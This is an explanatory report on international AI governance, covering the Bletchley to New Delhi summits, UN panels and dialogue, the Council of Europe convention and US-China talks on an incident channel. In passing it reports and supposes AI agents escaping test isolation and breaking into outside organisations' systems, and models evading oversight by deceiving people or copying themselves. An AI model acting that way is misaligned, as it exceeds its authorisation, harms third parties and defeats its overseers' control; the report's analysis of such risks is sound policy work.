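# Why states agree that AI can cause serious harm across borders but have done little about it together

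## What is a cross-border AI harm, and what would acting on it together involve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built in one country can harm people in another, and since 2023 governments, including those of the United States and China, have said so jointly. In November of that year, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They have made few binding commitments since, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls the international response "overwhelmingly non-binding".

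A cross-border AI harm is damage that an AI system does to people or computer systems in one state when someone built, ran or directed the AI in another. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, uses a somewhat wider definition, which covers any harm whose scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state's borders. She expects such harms to become more frequent because companies already develop, host and sell AI across several jurisdictions. The harms range from a single person's grievance against a foreign company to events that Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call catastrophic, a word they reserve for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population.

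### Four kinds of harm

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause: people misuse AI, AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, or the spread of AI slowly damages institutions that nobody set out to attack. For a question about states, it helps to sort the risks instead by which government could have stopped the harm.

Misuse is the most familiar case. Criminals in one country use a model from a second country, on rented servers in a third, to break into hospitals in a fourth. The hospitals' government can improve their security, but it cannot arrest the attackers or switch off the model without help from abroad. The developer's government can supervise only its own companies. Biological weapons make countries even more dependent on each other, since a pathogen made in a country with weak safeguards would spread even to those with the strongest. Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes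 bottlenecks, so that one motivated person "could potentially" do what once took a team of experts. The case for joint action on biological weapons relies heavily on this claim about what might become possible.

AI can cause harm across borders without anyone intending it, through an accident or a loss of control. Suppose a company sets a difficult test for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, and the agent finds a gap in the test's isolation and enters a foreign firm's servers without authorisation. In 2026, agents under test at American AI companies did break into outside organisations' systems. The victim's government has no say in how a foreign laboratory isolates its experiments, and it may never learn what happened unless the laboratory or the laboratory's government tells it. Chesterman points out that a few private firms in a few jurisdictions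 decide what frontier AI to build, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Most governments have no authority over any of these firms.

Military escalation involves at least two sides. For example, one state's automated defences could mistake a rival's exercise for an attack and respond before an officer has checked, and the rival's systems could then respond in the same way. Tran lists miscalculation in AI-assisted nuclear command among the possible harms of this sort. This remains hypothetical, but AI in weapons is already common. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. A government can remove some of the danger by keeping people in charge of its own weapons, but it cannot do the same for its rival's weapons,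 and its generals may worry that the slower side will lose.

Harm can also come from content and services that people receive from abroad. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI for defamation after its chatbot, ChatGPT, falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, and it was unclear which country's courts would have heard it or which country's law would have applied. She also imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local government can pursue the local firm, but the American developer's legal responsibility is unsettled.

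The case for acting together is weakest for this last kind of harm. A government can fine or block a service in its own market, and a market as large as the European Union's may influence rules elsewhere. Chesterman thinks governments can deal with bias and unsafe products largely by making existing human rights and product liability law apply to AI. Small states with weak courts have much less power to influence companies in these ways. Even a large state cannot protect itself this way from pathogens, escaped agents or automated escalation, because controlling its domestic market does not give it control over the source of the danger.

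These kinds overlap in practice. A terrorist group's AI-guided drone attack is misuse, and it could also start a war.

### What states can promise one another

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "convention" or a "protocol" can be a treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, added specific duties on ozone-depleting chemicals to a general framework treaty of 1985. If a treaty requires ratification (a state's later, formal consent), signing it does not yet bind the state, but the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the IAEA, the nuclear agency.

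A non-binding commitment is a declaration or pledge that creates no legal duty. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations; the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment as an example. Canada's Department of Justice says such texts may still carry political or moral force. Parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may even have become binding through later custom, though states did not originally intend it to bind them. Chesterman argues against dismissing non-binding agreements, because human rights law grew largely from commitments that many states joined and that demanded little of each. That took much of a century, however, and he doubts there is as much time to deal with AI.

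Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. A UN expert panel, quoted by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying. It is meant to catch cheats, deter others from cheating, and let honest parties trust one another. In a two-sided arms agreement, the opponents usually check each other. Agreements among many states often need institutions for verification, such as the regular review conferences described in nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Verification and implementation*.

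Consensus here means a procedure that lets any one state block a decision, not a shared opinion about AI's dangers. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In November 2026, the parties agreed to two more years of discussion but made no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed.

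States can choose other procedures. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty's text by a two-thirds vote unless the states present decide otherwise. UN committees also vote. On 25 November 2026, one of them approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). But under the Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, so a majority that outvotes the leading AI powers may end up with a treaty that does not bind them.

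No authority stands above states to make them keep their promises. A treaty in force binds its parties, but when one of them commits a serious breach, the main remedy under the Vienna Convention is for the others to suspend or end the treaty, wholly or in part. That can be a real punishment under a trade agreement, but it is an odd one for breaking a limit on a dangerous technology, because it means that other states stop observing the limit too. If the parties dispute whether suspension is justified and cannot settle the matter within twelve months, any of them can start a conciliation procedure. The convention lets them go directly to the International Court of Justice only for disputes over peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty may override. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United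 States and China, can veto them. Enforcement against either of those two countries therefore depends on what other states are able and willing to withhold or inflict.

AI adds another gap, between states and companies, because a treaty generally applies to a private developer only when a government turns it into domestic law. In the non-binding Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman finds this contrast telling.

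### Six levels of cooperation

Concerted action means steps states take together that change what they or their companies do. The table below ranks the forms it can take, roughly by how much they require of states.

| Level | What states do | Example outside AI | What it costs a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Declare a common view of a danger | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Some embarrassment if its conduct contradicts its words |
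| Shared facts | Pool research and accept a joint assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Money and experts, and some freedom to dispute the evidence |
| Incident notification | Warn one another of serious events | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Admission of failures and exposure of weak points |
| Common standards | Apply compatible technical rules | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Changes to domestic rules, and less room to attract firms with lax ones |
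| Mutual limits | Cap or give up an activity | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A capability that a rival may secretly keep |
| Verified and enforced limits | Accept checks, and consequences for cheating | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Secrecy at military and industrial sites, and the option of cheating cheaply |

The levels are ordered by how much states give up, regardless of legal form. Two governments can set up an incident channel, a fixed line for warning each other of a serious AI event, by signing a treaty or by exchanging telephone numbers. States can also skip levels.

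Several of the bodies in the table have served as models for governing AI. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes early proposals that borrowed from the IPCC, ICAO and the IAEA, and expects overlapping institutions to divide the work, with none in charge of the rest. At the level of shared facts, the AI counterpart would be a regular joint assessment of what models can do. For the higher levels of cooperation, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists practical measures: common incident categories, event records that different countries can read, cross-border safety notifications, compatible evaluation methods and coordinated fixes. Nearly all of these fall under incident notification or common standards. They would require money and candour, but no state would have to stop building anything,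 and countries could keep different legal systems so long as their safety evidence was compatible.

States could also agree to mutual limits, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. This would demand fairly little of any state that never wanted to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chesterman, reviewing Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, counts it among the few prohibitions that seem to be gaining ground. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more demanding limit, in which the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The two would be the first members of its governing council, and each would check compliance independently. Both would have to give up the systems they are competing to build and tolerate each other's information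 gathering.

The two weapons treaties in the table show how large the last step is. Both ban an entire class of weapon, but the biological convention has no inspectorate, while the chemical convention has a full verification system. That system includes challenge inspections, which one party can request at another's sites. UIA, an encyclopedia of world problems, describes these inspections as a novelty for a universal disarmament treaty.

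### Rival explanations of the gap

Why have governments that agree on the danger done so little about it together? There are five main answers.

- The agreement is shallow: governments signed the same words without agreeing on the risks, on the safeguards or on who should set them, a lack of consensus that Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds among companies as well.
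- Incentives favour racing: institutions may want stronger safeguards and still fear losing ground to faster rivals, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes.
- Nobody can check compliance: a state that cannot see what a rival's laboratories are doing has little reason to trust the rival's promise.
- The diplomatic machinery is missing: the existing forums are slow, scattered, short of money or open to a single state's veto.
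- Restraint is not yet justified: the dangers are uncertain enough, and the benefits large enough, that binding limits now would be a mistake.

Under the last of these, unlike the rest, the gap is not a failure. It draws on a real dilemma, which Chesterman traces to the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early rules are easy to make but rest on guesswork, and by the time the risks are clear, acting on them has become expensive.

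Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict trouble at different levels of cooperation. Difficulty with verification should mainly hinder agreements on limits, and it doesn't justify governments failing to warn one another about accidents. Racing should also mainly hinder limits, although a state in a race may prefer to hide its failures too. If governments make little progress even on establishing shared facts and notifying one another, where they have little to lose, then shallow agreement or weak institutions become the more likely cause.

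## What have governments agreed at AI summits and the United Nations, and what followed?

Between November 2023 and the end of 2026, governments held four global AI summits, passed several UN resolutions, opened one treaty for signature and launched two scientific assessments of AI's risks. Most of this work falls within the two least demanding levels of cooperation, shared words and shared facts. The United States and China both signed the first and fourth summit declarations, but the fourth no longer included the warning of catastrophic harm.

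### The four summits

The British government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. In the text, which the UK government published, the signatories said the danger came from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do something other than what people want. They were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

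Their promises were weaker than their warning. The signatories resolved to work together through existing forums, to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, to support a research network on frontier AI safety, and to keep a global dialogue going. On the risks of frontier models, they would "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which left each government to decide whether to act at all. The only date in the text was 2024, when they planned to meet again.

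A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the European Union and the heads of ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not in the group, so from the first summit onwards it joined the general declaration but not the practical work on models.

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union issued a leaders' declaration with an annexed statement of intent on safety science. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a third text. China signed none of the three. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' text either. Mexico and New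 Zealand signed it, although they had not signed at Bletchley.

The ministers at Seoul used the word "severe" instead of Bletchley's "catastrophic", but they were much more specific about the risks. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives two examples. One is a model that gives meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

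The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without added safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. No other summit text comes as close to a common limit on AI development. A threshold does not restrict anyone by itself, but governments must agree on what to measure and how much is too much before they can agree on a limit.

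Governments did not set the thresholds on time. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained none. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, had promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds, so in practice each developer was left to decide what counted as severe. About sixty countries, including China and India, backed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not sign, Reuters reported at the time. The signatories listed AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" among their priorities. They praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing work on safety but did not repeat the warnings of catastrophic or severe harm. The hosts had renamed the event from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", and Chesterman notes that many attendees thought it was more a trade show for AI than a forum for managing it.

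The United States and Britain returned for the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had joined it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

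The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the full text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The usual verbs are "recognize" and "take note of", and the signatories mostly take note of optional platforms and guidelines for spreading AI more widely. One sentence seems to be directly based on the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. The 2026 version reads "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

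Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the New Delhi list. The softer wording doesn't prove that these governments changed their minds about the danger. India built its summit around access and development, and a government can endorse a declaration on those subjects while still fearing AI-made pathogens. The need to please both Washington and Beijing doesn't explain the softer wording, because both had accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023. But the summits did stop building on their own work. Seoul's thresholds were the obvious next step after Bletchley, and neither of the later declarations took them up.

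### The United Nations

The summits left out most of the world. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted hundreds of AI guides and principles but found none that was "truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage". Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, cites its estimate that only members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, belonged to all of the seven most important initiatives outside the UN, while a hundred states belonged to none.

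The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. Such resolutions are recommendations and create no legal duty. Both were adopted without a vote. The United States led the first, adopted on 21 March, which covers only non-military AI. In it, the Assembly asks states not to use systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Seoul leaders later credited it with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". China led the second, adopted on 1 July, on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use AI. Both resolutions could pass easily because neither required any government to stop doing anything.

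In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, again without a vote. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reports the criticism that negotiators settled for terms weak enough for everyone to accept. Chesterman recalls that there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious new institutions at the summit where members adopted the compact. The compact did, however, promise a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments about it.

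UN members kept both promises within two years. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, also without a vote, that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives the resolution's number as 79/325 and says the panel came from a recommendation by the advisory body.

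The appearance of unanimity ended on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and 117 states voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

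The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions. Nearly all the states that voted supported establishing shared facts, but the United States, whose companies build many of the most capable models, opposed the panel. About 70 members recorded no vote.

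The panel that the United States objected to can only write reports. Its experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce an annual assessment of existing research. They cannot inspect laboratories or set rules, and their findings do not bind the governments that appointed them.

The panel presented its first report at the opening session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main findings. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The length of software task that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, and reliable ways to control the agents are not keeping up. The panel also warns that by the time the evidence on a risk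 is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, told UN News that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and "governments' ability to adapt" (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

The two chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicize the panel's evidence. This is a sensible way to keep rival governments reading the same report, but it leaves the decision about what to do to the dialogue.

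The dialogue was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations. More than 60 ministers attended. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who stressed AI adoption and economic growth. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, but these were his own proposals and were not binding.

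The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Such a summary records the chairs' view of what delegates said, so no government has to endorse any of it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists what the chairs called areas of "emerging convergence". One is that AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging social, economic and ethical implications. Another is that persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds human rights, the protection of children and closer international cooperation to the recurring themes.

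The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A country with little AI of its own may well believe the warnings about catastrophe and still care more about getting access. But governments are unlikely to negotiate limits on AI in a forum where most of them want more of it sooner.

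The dialogue's future is also uncertain. Its current mandate ends with its second session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel's members serve until 2029. Voting has also become more divided. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance with the support of less than half of the membership.

By then, the United States and China were each gathering partners elsewhere. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Tanner and colleagues describe the Chinese project as an attempt to build an alternative institutional structure. Neither initiative focuses mainly on severe harm, and having both makes it less likely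 that the two powers will do practical work together in any single forum.

### Shared science, joint tests and company reports

Some governments have also helped produce the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, and about thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first edition. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, where ministers promised to work together on later versions. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Its writers, like the UN panel, review existing research and leave policy to governments.

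Experts and officials who discussed the summer's meetings with Tanner and colleagues thought that governments' views of the risks were converging, partly because of the two reports. Both reports cover threats to biological security, disruption to jobs and harms that have already happened, such as cyberattacks and harassment with faked images. Both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The reports' agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and both draw on the same research.

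Chatham House is more pessimistic about shared facts. It argues that countries increasingly live in "incompatible information environments" and disagree even about whose evidence counts. The reports are evidence against a strong version of that claim, because experts from rival countries wrote joint assessments. They are weaker evidence about governments, which can reject the body that produces an assessment without disputing its findings, as the United States did when it voted against the UN panel.

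The network of AI safety institutes comes closest to joint practical work on frontier models. These institutes are government bodies that test AI systems and study their dangers. Britain and the United States set up the first ones around the time of the Bletchley summit. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, the leaders at Seoul then expressed a "shared ambition" to link such bodies and planned a first meeting in San Francisco later that year. The network met there in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union.

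Its members have since run several joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined the same openly available model from Meta. Later rounds tested models in a range of languages and then tested AI agents. The main aim was to improve the tests themselves. If institutes in two countries put the same questions to the same model and get different scores, neither government can rely on the other's results, and a common safety threshold would mean different things in different places. The joint tests therefore help prepare for the standards the Seoul ministers had in mind.

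The network has no power over companies, though, and its strength depends on how each government treats its own institute. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre has voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers, three of which it announced in May 2026. A month later, President Trump signed an order that set up a separate voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. The Treasury and the security agencies lead that scheme, and the centre's parent body is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would contribute to the centre's testing.

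The institutes are also short of money. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, which is less than the large private laboratories spend in a week. China is outside the network, so the joint tests don't help establish common methods between China and the United States, the two countries with the most computing power.

The G7 has instead worked through companies. In 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process, its members agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, has invited companies to report publicly on how they follow the code. Readers can compare what developers say about testing, security and incidents, but no one audits the reports.

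G7 officials updated this reporting framework in May 2026. When the leaders met at Évian in France the following month, their declarations did not mention the process. They had invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch and discussed incident sharing, among other things. Their firmest commitments on AI concerned children, including action against AI-generated abuse material. The framework continues without the leaders' involvement because it needs only officials and willing companies, but pressure from leaders would have been one of the few ways to get reluctant companies to report.

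### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed that day, along with several smaller European states. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed in 2025, but China has not signed.

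The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It then binds only those that have ratified it. They must make sure that public bodies respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They must also assess the risks of AI systems, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the parties, but the convention does not provide for inspections or penalties.

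The convention's exemptions limit how far it covers cross-border harm. It does not apply to national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, so most of the danger of military escalation is outside its scope. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. That exception would probably cover an AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into a foreign hospital's computer systems. Even so, a party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to deal with those companies by other means, so two parties could treat the same laboratory differently.

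The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further, though it applies only in the Union's 27 member states. It is directly binding, carries fines, and covers foreign companies that sell AI in the European market. In 2026 the Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, but the transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

### How far the agreements go

The table places each instrument on the scale of cooperation.

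| Instrument | Members | US and China | Legal force | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Both | Non-binding | Shared words |
| Seoul statements, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | US only | Non-binding | Shared words, with a plan for thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries | China only | Non-binding | Shared words |
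| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 countries and 2 organisations | Both | Non-binding | Shared words |
| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Adopted by the General Assembly without a vote | Both | Non-binding | Shared words |
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | 40 experts | China voted for the members, US against | None; advisory | Shared facts |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all 193 UN members | Both entitled to attend | None; a forum | Shared words |
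| International AI Safety Report | Experts from about 30 countries | Both in the first edition | None; advisory | Shared facts |
| Institute network, 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | US only | Non-binding | Shared facts, and early work on standards |
| G7 reporting framework | G7 members and willing companies | US only | Voluntary | Common standards, unchecked |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European and other signatories | US has signed, China has not | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Common standards |
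| EU AI Act, 2024 | 27 EU members | Neither, but their companies must comply to sell in the EU | Binding | Common standards, enforced |

Some governments have gone beyond verbal agreement on AI. The clearest example is the EU's AI Act, under which 27 states gave up separate control over much of their AI law and now require companies from elsewhere to obey common rules. But those states already shared a market, a legislature and a court before frontier AI became a concern. Their success suggests that states can act together on AI when they have shared institutions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether rivals without such institutions could do the same.

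The institute network is a better test because its members share no court and joined voluntarily. Their officials have done substantive work together, but all the members are on friendly terms with the United States, and companies do not have to change or withhold a model that does badly in a joint test. The convention would create legal duties, but it broadly exempts the military and security uses that governments guard most closely.

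Chatham House concludes that no international institution has yet delivered "substantial progress" on governing AI worldwide. The table supports this if progress means restraint that applies to both leading powers, since no entry that includes both the United States and China goes beyond shared facts. *Global Governance of AI*, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for international limits on AI, also found no initiative that dealt with compliance or emergency response. It dates from before the UN panel began work, but the panel writes reports and the dialogue ends in a chairs' summary, so neither fills either gap.

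The lack of an emergency procedure is more surprising than the lack of limits, because early warning requires much less of states. The Seoul leaders mentioned "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" as possible joint work for their institutes, and the G7 discussed sharing information about incidents two years later. Yet outside the European Union, no instrument in the table requires governments to warn one another promptly of a serious AI event. Weak forums or shallow agreement seem to explain this omission better than the race to develop AI or the difficulty of checking compliance.

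## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have talked directly about AI since 2023, alongside the summits and the UN meetings. They have agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that there should be a channel for AI incidents. American officials said the two countries had agreed on more after their presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but they gave few details, and China's account of the meeting is much more general.

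### Talks under President Biden

Fudan University in Shanghai traces the AI dialogue to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco about two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Their stated purposes differed slightly. The Americans described open channels on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition", while the Chinese stressed carrying out what the two leaders had already agreed. Geopolitechs considers it meaningful that the two sides could discuss AI safety calmly at all.

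In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. This is still the two countries' most specific agreement about AI. But it probably required little of either government, and it included no way to check compliance. It also leaves much of the danger in place, because a human could still decide to launch based on an AI system's false report of an incoming attack.

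The next official round took place in September 2026, more than two years after Geneva. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under President Trump.

### A second start in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) called it the first visit by an American president since 2017. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would hold talks on AI. The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The two governments had already started such a dialogue in Geneva.

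The phrase "standard guardrails" also came out of the Beijing meeting. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the two governments had not said on the record what these would cover. It also reported that the leaders discussed autonomous weapons and the misuse of models only in outline, and that the meeting produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

Diplomats and science officials shaped the Biden-era talks, but trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. Fudan's explanation is that the trade teams already meet often, so they offer a fairly stable line of contact. It expects them to steer the AI talks towards trade matters such as export controls. That could be a problem for incident warnings, which both countries need even during trade disputes.

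### The September texts

A few days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry said the meeting included the countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently meaning the first of the new series. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

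Trump's public position was quite different. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said AI's development must always be "under human control". Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match.

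Each government then published its own list of results. The White House published its list as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet's passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the AI content of the two lists.

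| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | The countries agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The countries agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

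The two versions are so similar that officials probably settled the wording together. The obvious difference is the name of the technology, which the Chinese text calls "AI" throughout. On 22 September Trump had announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

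The dispute may not matter much in practice, because the White House uses the new name for all AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which nobody has built yet. If an official read "SI incident" that way, the channel would cover almost nothing, and would exclude an ordinary AI agent that hacks a foreign hospital. A shared definition of an incident would settle what the channel covers, whichever name the governments prefer.

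Neither text contains such a definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

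Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested different answers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included both deliberate attacks and research accidents.

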